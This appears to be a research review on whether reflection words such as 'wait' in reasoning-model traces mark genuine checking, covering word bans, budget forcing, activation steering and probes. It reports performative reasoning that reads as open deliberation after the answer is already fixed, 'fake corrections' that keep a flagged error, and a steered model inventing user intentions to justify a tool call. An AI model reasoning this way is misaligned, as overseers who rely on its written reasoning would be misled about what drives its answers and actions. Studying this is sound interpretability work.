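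Datta and colleagues also tried three harder tests: AIME 2026, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (questions from many academic subjects). With smoothing, the share of reasoning tokens that came after the last change of answer was 33% on AIME, 60% on GPQA Diamond and 67% on Humanity's Last Exam. Without smoothing, the shares were 16%, 46% and 50%. Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam was only 5.2%, so most of the answers that settled early on that test were wrong.

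### Changes of plan

Some reflections change the method as well as the answer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for these reflections in more than a million traces. They collected the traces at regular points while training three fairly small models with reinforcement learning. All three models worked on MATH-500. The smallest also worked on cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car.

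A trace counted as containing a *shift* only if it included a cue such as "wait", "actually" or "scratch that" and the model then revised its plan, for instance by rejecting a hypothesis or switching method. OpenAI's model GPT-4o judged whether the plan had changed, and doubtful cases counted as no shift. In a trial on 20 traces, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18. The annotators found the task difficult, and any two of them agreed, on average, on only about 70% of the traces.

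Shifts occurred in 6.31% of traces overall. The table includes two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, that the researchers tested for comparison.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift (%) | Accuracy without a shift (%) | Accuracy with a shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.65 | 32.7 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.22 | 9.6 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.32 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
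| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.50 | 66.1 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.04 | 45.7 | 28.2 |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 2.51 | 65.8 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 4.96 | 54.3 | 20.4 |

For the smallest model, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also report accuracy over all three tasks together, which was 2.57% with a shift and 16.44% without. This comparison is misleading because about 83% of the shifts came from Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved, with or without a shift. Comparing accuracy on mathematics alone is fairer, and the gap there is still large.

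The gap doesn't establish that shifts are "generally harmful", as the researchers call them. Harder problems probably lead to more shifts as well as more wrong answers. When the researchers compared traces on the same problem, the smallest model's gap in mathematics shrank from about 18 points to about 8. Even on a single problem, a model is more likely to change its plan in a trace that has already gone wrong. To tell whether a shift does harm, we would need to know how the same trace would have ended without it.

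The crossword result suggests the opposite, but it is based on only about 1,000 traces with a shift. In another analysis of the crossword traces in the same paper, those with a shift were 6 points less accurate.

The test conditions may also have made shifts less useful. The mathematics prompt set a limit of 750 tokens, so a model that changed its plan halfway through had few tokens left to carry out the new one. Kang and colleagues' data show that a later version of DeepSeek-R1 needed about 2,200 tokens on average to reach its first answer on the same set of problems.

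### Uncertainty and reconsidering on request

A change of plan might still help when the model is unsure. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token,

H = −Σ p log p

averaged over the trace. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. Among the most uncertain fifth of the smallest model's mathematics traces, those with a shift were 7 points less accurate than those without. Among the remaining traces, the gap was 23 points. Shifts therefore went with a smaller disadvantage when the model was uncertain, but not with an advantage.

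Results were better when the researchers prompted the reconsideration themselves. After a model answered, they queried it again and added "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The smallest model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. In a smaller experiment with three other wordings, the gain was concentrated in cases where the model had been uncertain. A one-standard-deviation increase in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, multiplied the odds of a correct second answer by 2.2 to 2.5, after adjusting for whether the first answer was correct.

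The paper's counts of repaired and spoiled answers show how the second attempt changed accuracy in mathematics.

| Model | First answers right (%) | Wrong answers repaired (%) | Right answers spoiled (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2 | 23 | 23 | +8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1 | 34 | 17 | +6.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2 | 22 | 37 | −4.2 |

The smallest model changed right answers to wrong ones at the same rate as it changed wrong answers to right ones. Its score rose only because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Correcting answers still took some ability, since a random change to a wrong answer in mathematics would hardly ever make it right. But the second attempts give no evidence that the model could tell which of its answers needed changing. Qwen2.5-7B did better in this respect and Llama 3.1-8B did worse. Every version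 of the prompt asked the model to reconsider, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that request from the effect of simply trying again.

### Do later solutions do damage?

Many traces contain several complete solutions to the same problem. In *FoE* (short for "forest of errors"), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that the first is usually the best and that later ones can lead a model into error. They linked each error in a trace to the earlier error it built on, forming trees. Qwen3-8B's first solutions on AIME 2025 averaged 6.9 such trees, and its later ones 8.1.

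They compared first and later solutions from five models on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, leaving out cases where both were right. In 13.0% to 21.2% of the remaining cases, the first solution was right and the later one was wrong, while in only 0.9% to 7.1% the later solution corrected a wrong first one. In the rest, both were wrong. Later solutions therefore corrected about 1% to 8% of wrong first solutions, close to Qwen3-8B's rate on the two AIME tests in the earlier table.

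The claim that later solutions introduce more errors than they correct is harder to accept, because Kang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose by 2.9 points after its first answer. The two studies may be measuring different things, since a model can work out a wrong alternative and still return to its first answer at the end.

Another result in *FoE* suggests that later solutions do not seriously reduce accuracy. If they determined Qwen3-8B's final answers, discarding them should raise accuracy by 4 or 5 points on each test, based on the paper's figures. The researchers ended traces early, once several prompts for an immediate answer had all produced the same one. This shortened the traces by about 45%, but accuracy rose only from 61.1% to 61.3% on AIME 2025 and stayed at 58.8% on GPQA Diamond. The removed text seems to have neither helped nor hurt accuracy much.

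Later solutions were also less stable. Jiang and colleagues took solutions that Qwen3-8B had got right, cut them off at various points and had the model finish each one 100 times. The new endings were wrong 0.7% of the time for first solutions and about 18% for later ones. Part of this difference may arise because later solutions came only from problems on which the model wrote more than one, and those problems may have been harder.

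### The proofreading objection

A capable model's reflections should mostly confirm its first answers, so a high share of confirmations doesn't show that the reflections are empty. If 81 of a model's 100 first answers are right, a perfect check would confirm all 81. Text after the last change of answer isn't necessarily wasted either. A proofreader who finds her last misprint on page 40 of 60 still has to read the other twenty pages, because she can't know in advance that they are clean.

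This objection is sound, but it doesn't show that the model's reflections are real checks. Someone who turns the pages without reading them also changes nothing. The difference appears only on pages with misprints, so to tell a real check from a repetition, we have to ask whether it catches errors when there are errors to catch. We can express this as a likelihood ratio:

P(answer kept | answer right) / P(answer kept | answer wrong)

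A reflection that only repeats the answer keeps right and wrong answers at the same rate, so the ratio of the first rate to the second is 1. The ratio is higher for a check that is better at catching errors.

In the table of 100 traces, the model kept 80 of its 81 right first answers. If the 14 traces that stayed wrong also kept their first answers, a right first answer was about 1.3 times as likely to survive reflection as a wrong one. The probability that a first answer is right would then rise from 81% to 85% once a reader sees it survive. On the same assumption, and if reflection spoiled no right answers, the ratio for Qwen3-8B would be about 3 on MATH-500 and about 1.02 on AIME 2024. A "let me double-check" from that model would therefore be useful evidence that a surviving answer is right on MATH-500, the easier test, but almost no evidence on AIME 2024.

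A likely reason is that a model often checks its work with the same knowledge that produced it. A writer who believes that "accommodate" has one "m" will miss the mistake even when proofreading carefully, but she will probably notice a letter she mistyped. Easy problems may produce more errors like the mistyped letter. So a model that misses an error may still have checked its work, but the check didn't help the reader.

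Jiang and colleagues made the task easier by telling Qwen3-8B that there was an error early in its trace. While the model was still writing its first solution, it truly corrected the error in 67.1% of cases. In later solutions, 64.2% of responses were what the researchers call fake corrections, where the model changed the wording but kept using the wrong result. In another 31.1%, it refused to correct the error or left it in place, so less than 5% were true corrections. By then the model had also built more text on the error, which may have made it harder to undo. The experiment tests whether a model repairs an error it has been told about, and noticing one unaided is probably harder.

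Some checks in ordinary traces do catch errors. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. But ordinary traces are an incomplete test of the checks because, unlike tests with planted mistakes, they contain only the errors the model happened to make.

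## What happens when the words are removed or inserted

Ordinary traces can't show whether a word like "wait" has an effect of its own, because a model may write it mainly after making a mistake. Traces containing the word could then end in wrong answers more often, even if removing it wouldn't improve the answers.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) found this kind of contrast with trace length in *s1*. They had a model answer each competition problem repeatedly until a trace came in under a length limit. Lower limits gave higher accuracy, probably because short traces are often the ones that took the right approach from the start. But accuracy also rose when they lengthened traces by making the model continue after it tried to stop.

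When experimenters add or remove a word themselves, where it appears no longer depends on the difficulty of the question. These experiments need access to a model's probabilities or internal activity, so most of them use open models.

### Banning the words

The best-known ban is NoWait, which Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They chose the words from 32 runs of QwQ-32B on the 2025 AIME. The list consists of interjections ("wait", "hmm", "oh" and "ah"), words for checking ("check", "double-check" and "verify"), words for other options ("alternative", "alternatively", "another" and "other") and the everyday words "but", "however", "maybe", "again", "now" and "any". They also banned tokens that contain one of these words, after excluding accidental matches such as "Ohio" by hand. Unless they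 also excluded "know" and "many", which contain "now" and "any", the ban covered those words.

NoWait pushes the probability of every banned token to practically zero, and the other tokens share what is left in proportion:

p′(v) = p(v) / (1 − b)

Here p(v) is the original probability of an allowed token v, p′(v) is its new probability, and b is the total probability of the banned tokens. Suppose that after "That makes 20 euros" a model assigns "Wait" a probability of 0.5, "Let" (as in "Let me go over that") 0.3, and "So", which leads to the final answer, 0.2. With "Wait" banned, "Let" rises to 0.6 and "So" to 0.4. The chance that the model starts a check falls only from 80% to 60%, even though "Wait" no longer appears at all.

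The table shows accuracy on three mathematics competitions without and with the ban.

| Model | AMC 2023 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 | 13–16% |

Most of these changes in accuracy are too small to interpret. Each AIME has 30 problems and the researchers ran each test five times, so a change of 2 percentage points is three attempts out of 150. Some gains may also come from more traces finishing within the 32,768-token limit, because unfinished traces counted as wrong.

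The ban reduced accuracy more elsewhere. On four tests with images, accuracy fell in all eight comparisons, by 0.1 to 7.3 points. The largest loss was on EMMA-mini, where Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking fell from 34.8% to 27.5% and wrote 60% less. The three smaller Qwen3 models, which learned from the outputs of larger ones, lost over 5 points on AIME 2024 and over 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that imitation makes a model depend on the form of the traces it learned from. But the size of these models could also be the reason, since they had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for the Qwen3 model that did well under the ban.

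Removing a model's reasoning lowers accuracy far more than removing its words of self-reflection. When the researchers prompted Qwen3-32B to skip its reasoning, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 81.3% to 25.3%.

### Removing checks that only confirm

A more selective method targets reflections that only affirm what came before. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) used a language model to identify these in reasoning traces on 500 mathematics problems. They checked its labels by hand and found about 81% were right. The first word of a self-affirming reflection tended to have a lower probability than that of other reflections, which suggests that the reasoning model could easily have continued without it.

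The researchers therefore blocked "wait" only where its probability was below a threshold. With the threshold they preferred for each of five models, traces became 8.4% to 18.7% shorter, and average accuracy over four mathematics tests changed by less than 1 point.

The averages may hide losses on hard problems. At a threshold of 0.9, which leaves "wait" available only where the model is almost certain to write it, all five models scored 1.6 to 4.1 points lower on AIME 2024. Chance may account for part of this, since one of these models gained 6.3 points at a threshold of 0.3. Still, losses in all five models fit the researchers' explanation that high thresholds also remove some necessary reflections.

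### A longer list and a control

Banning reflection words might change a model's accuracy simply because it interferes with ordinary writing. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* tests this by also banning unrelated words such as "near", "large" and "total". Its list of reflection markers has about 30 words, including "I". The table gives the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

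| Test | No ban (%) | Markers banned (%) | Random words banned (%) | Words of similar frequency banned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 63.7 | 66.0 | 61.5 | 64.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 38.7 | 41.5 | 39.0 | 39.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 21.6 | 23.4 | 20.1 | 20.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.2 | 89.5 | 88.8 | 88.4 |

On GSM8K, the marker ban lowered the score by 1.7 points, but banning unrelated words lowered it more. On AIME 2024, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 15.1% to 10.1% under the marker ban, and to 7.3% and 10.0% under the two control bans. A drop after a marker ban is therefore weak evidence that reflection was helping, unless an equally disruptive ban on unrelated words causes a smaller drop.

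The gains call for the same caution because the experimenters limited answers to 4,096 tokens. Liu, Shen and colleagues found that the same two models average about 14,000 and 16,000 tokens on AIME 2024 when they have room. If banning the words shortens the traces, more of them would reach an answer before the limit.

The study also asked the models to avoid the markers. On MMLU-Pro this sometimes made "wait" more frequent, so asking a model not to use a word is a poor substitute for blocking it. When the markers were blocked, the 7-billion-parameter model still reflected in other words. In one GSM8K answer it wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and replaced 170 with 350. Another language model judged that almost none of the 7-billion-parameter model's reflective answers on GSM8K became unreflective when the markers were blocked. Such judgments are fallible,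 and Kou and colleagues found that automated judges can even show the opposite trend from human raters.

### Adding "Wait" when a model tries to stop

Muennighoff and colleagues call their method *budget forcing*. When the model produces the marker that ends its reasoning, the software replaces the marker with "Wait" and the model continues. In their example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait" is added, it counts again and finds three.

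The model, s1-32B, is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 traces from a Google model. Budget forcing raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. The gains levelled off at about six additions, and blocking too many of the model's attempts to finish could send it into repetitive loops.

They also compared "Wait" with other ways of making the model continue twice.

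| When the model tries to stop | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it stop | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Continue with no added word | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Add "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| Add "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Add "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

The model solved one more AIME problem with "Wait" than with "Hmm", and the two words tied on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. With either word, it solved 14 more of the 500 MATH-500 problems and about 9 more of the 198 GPQA Diamond problems than when it continued with no added word. So an added word seems to make continued reasoning more useful, but there is little sign that it has to be "Wait".

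Later studies found smaller or less reliable gains. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that forcing a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to keep reasoning left its accuracy about the same, and that forcing a 70-billion-parameter one could lower it. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports that adding "Wait" repeatedly first raised accuracy and then lowered it.

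*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) examines what models write after the added word. On AIME 2024, two additions raised the accuracy of three models by 1.7 to 3.3 points and left a fourth at 77.8%. After the first addition, 70% to 99% of answers stayed the same, depending on the model. After the second, 87% of DeepSeek-V3's responses repeated the previous response word for word. In one of Wu's examples, a model asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger gave the wrong answer, then the right one after one "Wait", then the wrong one again after another.

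Wu added "Wait" after a finished response, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues added it inside the reasoning, so the two methods may have different effects. In both cases, though, the user cannot know when to stop adding the word, because the model can either correct a wrong answer or abandon a right one.

A fall in accuracy among long traces doesn't always mean that answers got worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that when a 32-billion-parameter R1 model reasoned at length unprompted, its accuracy fell from 54.2% at 6,000–8,000 tokens to 47.3% at 12,000–16,000. Accuracy fell by almost the same amount when the model was forced to reason at length, which the researchers take as evidence that unprompted long reasoning does harm too.

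*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) offers another explanation for such declines. Accuracy among the traces still running can fall because traces with the right answer finish and are no longer counted. For example, if three of four traces are right and two of those three finish, accuracy drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. In the six models studied, traces still running kept or improved their answers. When an experimenter forces every trace to continue, none drops out, so a similar decline must have a different cause.

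### Strengthening and weakening reflection inside a model

Researchers can also change a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. *From Emergence to Control* compares the activations just before a model writes "wait" with those at similar tokens, such as full stops, that no reflection follows. The difference between the two averages is a direction v. During generation, the researchers replace the activation h at a chosen layer with

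h′ = h + α⟨h, v⟩v

where ⟨h, v⟩ measures how strongly the activation already points in the direction v. A positive α strengthens that component and a negative α weakens it. The direction differs substantially from the model's internal representation of the word "wait", so the method isn't just making one word more likely.

The table gives accuracy, with average length in tokens in brackets. The first four rows are for models that learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces.

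| Model and test | Weakened | Normal | "Wait" added | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 83.2% (3,716) | 84.1% (4,755) | 85.5% (10,122) | 87.4% (9,458) |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 91.2% (2,439) | 92.7% (3,585) | 93.1% (7,111) | 93.5% (8,959) |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 52.9% (3,319) | 55.8% (4,558) | 54.5% (9,629) | 58.2% (5,684) |
| 7B, GPQA Diamond | 26.5% (3,120) | 27.1% (3,696) | 32.0% (5,802) | 34.6% (6,513) |
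| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | – | 44.8% (1,294) | 46.0% (3,986) | 56.8% (2,671) |

Strengthening the direction usually raised accuracy, often by more than adding "Wait" did. On AIME 2024 it did so with far fewer tokens, so greater length alone can't explain its advantage. But the researchers chose the α that gave the best results on a tenth of the data, and larger values lowered accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B had the largest gain in the table, 12 points, but it is a base model, and such models can gain a lot just from answering in a more suitable format.

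Weakening the direction lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.9 points in all six comparisons for the two models that learned from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers write that this often cut output length by more than half, but their results show reductions of 11% to 32%.

Steering also affects more than reflection. *ReflCtrl* (2025) uses a similar method on two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. On GSM8K, steering cut the tokens in reflective steps by 75% to 85%, but it also cut other reasoning tokens by 34% to 44%. Because the study identified reflection by keywords, some of the "other" text may have been reflection in different words. Either way, a change in accuracy after steering can't be attributed to the reflective steps alone.

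### How a word can matter and still be replaceable

Adding a word can change an answer even though banning it often makes little difference. These findings are compatible because a word can have an effect and still be replaceable. It has an effect if the text that follows would have been different without it, and it is replaceable if another word would have led to much the same text.

The first word of a trace provides the clearest evidence that one word can redirect a model. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* that models trained on both direct solutions and DeepSeek-R1's traces tended to backtrack and verify after "Okay", and to reason straight ahead after "To". Starting with words like "Okay" improved performance by up to 60% on questions such as "What is 6 + 3 in base-7?", while the direct style did better on simple questions about capital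 cities. "Okay" doesn't express doubt, so its effect probably comes from the kind of trace it usually began in training.

There is also evidence that different words can introduce the same check. In a problem about arranging books, Liu, Shen and colleagues restarted a model four times from a point where it had written "Wait". It rechecked its work every time, but two of the restarts didn't use "wait" and began instead with "Let me double-check" and "Just to make sure I didn't make a mistake". At another "Wait" in the same trace, three of the four restarts went straight on to the calculation. Banning the word would probably have changed little at the first point, but at the second it would have made a recheck less likely.

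In *Aha-Flow Distillation*, Wang and Peng (2026) separated wording from content by having a model replace markers like "wait" in traces with statements such as "I'm checking". They instructed it to keep every calculation, dead end and correction. Adding the rewritten traces to the training of two Qwen3 models raised average accuracy by 0.5 and 1.1 points. The gains are small and the training changed in other ways too, but the models improved even though some of the traces they learned from lacked "wait".

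A model banned from using words of self-reflection may still check its work in other words, or without writing the check down, so unchanged accuracy doesn't show that it did no checking. A ban's effects can also cancel out. If it removes checks that would have corrected five answers and prevents second thoughts that would have made five others wrong, accuracy stays the same. To detect this, researchers would have to compare results question by question, over enough runs to separate the ban's effect from ordinary variation.

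A ban's effect is also hard to detect from accuracy. Qwen3-8B's later reflections raised its average accuracy by only about 4 points, so even if a ban removed all of them, the drop would be hard to tell from chance on a test with 30 problems.

A gain from an added "Wait" also does not show that the ones a model writes by itself have the same effect. Budget forcing adds the word only when the model is about to stop, but models also write it in the middle of their reasoning. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes uses before a jump in the probability of the answer, which tend to extend or reconsider the reasoning, from uses after it, which tend to double-check or restate a result. Most added "Waits" probably resemble the second kind, but they also keep the model from stopping, so part of any gain may come from the extra text in which it can try again.

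To test the words a model writes by itself, researchers could stop a trace just before a "wait" and have the model complete it many times with that word and many times with a neutral word such as "Next". If the model corrected more mistakes after "wait", the word would be helping at that point. If it corrected the same number after both words, the researchers would still have to read the "Next" completions to see whether the model had made the same check in other words.

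## What goes on inside a model when the words appear

If a model checks its work without writing the check down, experiments that add or remove words can miss it. Researchers therefore also study the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it generates text. They train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict from the activations which answer the model will eventually give. The word "wait" may reflect a real reconsideration if this prediction is still changing when the model writes it, but may be a habit if the prediction settled long before.

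### How a probe reads an answer early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes on two large open models, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. They had each model answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a test in 57 subjects, and recorded its activations at every token. They labelled each trace with the letter the model finally chose, whether or not it was correct. During training, each probe received only the activations from the start of a trace up to a random point and predicted that letter. They then ran the probes at every point in traces from new questions. In a hypothetical trace, a probe might give B a probability of 40% after the first paragraph and 95% after the tenth.

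The probe has to combine many tokens, because no single token reliably carries the answer. In simplified form, it computes a weighted average

s = Σ aₜhₜ

where hₜ is the activation at token t and the weights aₜ add up to 1. The probe learns which tokens deserve more weight and turns s into a probability for each letter. On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, this kind of probe predicted the final answer correctly 88% of the time, averaged over all positions. A probe that used one token at a time managed 32%, and one trained on random labels managed 28%, which is about chance.

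A probe might still extract an answer that the model could not yet give. Boppana and colleagues therefore compared the probe with forced answering, in which they cut off the trace, added the end-of-reasoning marker and the start of an answer, and read the model's probabilities for the four answer letters. Forced answering is a useful check because it needs no training, but it makes the model answer where it would not normally stop. In two smaller DeepSeek models, forced answers matched the final answer less often in the second half of the reasoning, although the probe's accuracy did not fall.

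### Easy questions and hard ones

To find out how much a reader could tell from the words alone, Boppana and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each partial trace and name the answer the trace was heading for, or reply "N/A" if there was no clear sign.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start of the reasoning, while Gemini matched them only later. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer with over 90% confidence before the model wrote any reasoning. The model still wrote that it needed to "recall" the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such text *performative* because it reads as if the question were open when the activations already point strongly to one answer.

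On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured how differently the probe's accuracy and Gemini's accuracy rose during a trace, with 0 meaning they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The contrast between benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning on hard questions may be performative too.

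Part of the gap on easy questions arises because Gemini had instructions to reply "N/A" rather than guess early, whereas the probe always had to guess. But Gemini had the same instructions on the hard questions, so they don't explain the difference between the two tests. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident preserved 97% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68% of the tokens, so most of the text did little to improve its answers.

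Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question, since a large model may recall an answer that a small one has to work out. In smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the probe predicted the final answer to MMLU-Redux questions less accurately at the start, and in the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, its accuracy began near chance.

### Backtracking in confident responses

The researchers also had Gemini mark *inflection points*: backtracking ("No, that's wrong"), realizations ("I see now") and reconsiderations ("Let me reconsider"). They called a response highly confident if the probe's reading stayed at 90% or more throughout. The table gives the results on MMLU-Redux, where a step is a paragraph of reasoning.

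| Model | Highly confident responses | Inflection points per 100 steps in these | Inflection points per 100 steps in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 215 of 522 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-OSS | 124 of 514 | 5.3 | 9.6 |

The paper's abstract claims that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but the rates in less confident and more confident responses differ only by a factor of about two. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate of 3.8 per 100 steps implies that about 85% of its inflection points were in the less confident responses, but those responses also contained about 72% of the steps. Finding an inflection point would therefore raise the probability that the response is a less confident one only from 72% to 85%. A less confident response also doesn't have to contain a large shift, because the category includes responses in which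 the probe starts at 85% and climbs steadily.

Boppana and colleagues conclude that inflection points are genuine when they appear. Their results link these points to uncertainty, but a model could also have learned to write more second thoughts on questions that look difficult, whether or not it reconsiders anything. The count also leaves out many empty uses of "wait", because the researchers instructed Gemini to mark only real changes of course.

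Evidence about timing would be more convincing, because a written reconsideration that expresses a change inside the model should occur close to that change. The researchers looked for inflection points within ten steps of a 20% shift in the probe's leading answer. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common after such a shift as in other stretches of text. This pattern did not appear on GPQA Diamond, where GPT-OSS's inflection points were less common after a shift. The results varied substantially with the length of the window, and the researchers found no consistent link between inflection points and shifts in the probe's answer.

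In some traces the words and the activations do change together. In a question about Python 3, the probe predicted with 90% confidence that DeepSeek-R1 would choose an answer that fits Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote about the difference between the versions and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point.

### The point where the answer settles

Scalena and colleagues define a *commitment boundary* for each trace. Let pᵢ be the model's confidence in its answer when the researchers cut the trace off after sentence i and make it answer. The boundary i* is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

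Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

i* = the i for which Δᵢ is largest

If confidence after five successive sentences is 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.92, the fourth sentence is the boundary. The jump is usually abrupt. In OpenAI's smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

The boundary's position varied greatly between models. Google's Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens, depending on the test, while gpt-oss-20b reached it after 43% to 68%.

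To test whether the text before the boundary matters more, the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics. The model kept its answer in 61% of cases when they altered numbers up to the boundary, and in 95% when they altered numbers after it. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the model still had the intact text up to the boundary when the later numbers were altered, but it does show that the model could usually keep its answer despite damage to the later text.

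Scalena and colleagues then counted sentences with a word such as "wait", "but", "check" or "let's" among their first three words. In all three models they studied, these words were about as common after the boundary as before it. For instance, about 12% of Qwen3-14B's sentences began with "but", with similar rates before and after the boundary. "Let's" was slightly more common before the boundary in two of the models. The likelihood ratio of these words for the condition "the answer has not settled yet" is therefore close to 1.

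The researchers call the text after the boundary *epiphenomenal*, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. This lack of effect follows partly from how they define the boundary. If a late "wait" leads to a correction that makes the model much more confident in a new answer, the boundary moves to that correction, so successful corrections will rarely appear after it. The later checking may not be wasted, since researchers can locate the boundary only in hindsight. The similar frequency of self-reflection words on both sides of the boundary is more informative because it does not follow from the definition.

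### Whole responses and positions within them

*Reasoning Theater* links second thoughts to uncertainty, while *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* finds them just as often after the answer has settled as before. Both findings can be true, because the first paper compares whole responses and the second compares positions within a response.

Suppose a model writes "wait" in 2% of the sentences in its responses to easy questions and in 4.5% of those in its responses to hard ones, and the rate stays steady throughout each response. The word is then more than twice as common in responses to hard questions, but no more common after any given point in a response than before it. In this example, "wait" is evidence that the question was hard, but not that the model is reconsidering at that moment.

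The papers also studied different samples. Scalena and colleagues dropped traces for questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which would remove many of the responses that Boppana and colleagues classed as highly confident. This may also explain why Boppana and colleagues found that performative text depended on the question's difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more than the task. With the easiest questions gone, the effect of difficulty would be harder to see. The models, tests and ways of counting second thoughts differed too.

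The papers disagree about interpretation. Boppana and colleagues say that inflection points faithfully reflect the model resolving uncertainty, but their own timing results don't support this for individual passages. Both papers are consistent with a more cautious reading, in which second thoughts are modest evidence that the model was unsure at some stage of the response but very weak evidence that it is still undecided when they appear. Comparing the words before and after the boundary, separately for confident and less confident responses, would test this reading.

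### Decisions readable before the first word

A choice between two actions may be readable even earlier. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would call an external tool, such as a search function. Each probe used a single activation from just before the first token of reasoning. They tested two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two collections of requests, When2Call and BFCL. Given one case that ended in a tool call and one that didn't, the probe gave the tool-call case the higher score over 90% of the time for both models on both collections.

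The probe's predictions became less reliable about 5% to 10% of the way into the reasoning but were almost perfect by the end. The prediction made before the reasoning matched the one at the end in over 80% of cases, so it strongly indicated which action the model would choose, though the model sometimes chose the other one.

To test whether the activity also influences the choice, the researchers calculated the difference between the models' average early activations in cases with a tool call and in cases without one. They then steered the models by adding or subtracting a multiple of this difference while the model worked on 100 requests in each condition. The table shows how often the model's action changed under the strongest steering.

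| Model and requests | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the actions, so the results don't come from just any disturbance to the model.

The written reasoning often changed to fit the new action. A user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music. With the tool direction added, it wrote "Wait, maybe they want to play the baby Shark song" in its reasoning and set the volume to 100. Two language models classified how the reasoning had changed, and they agreed on 58 of Qwen3-4B's induced tool calls on When2Call. They classified 53 of these as inventing facts, default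 values or user intentions to support the action, and the other five as acknowledging an obstacle and then dismissing it.

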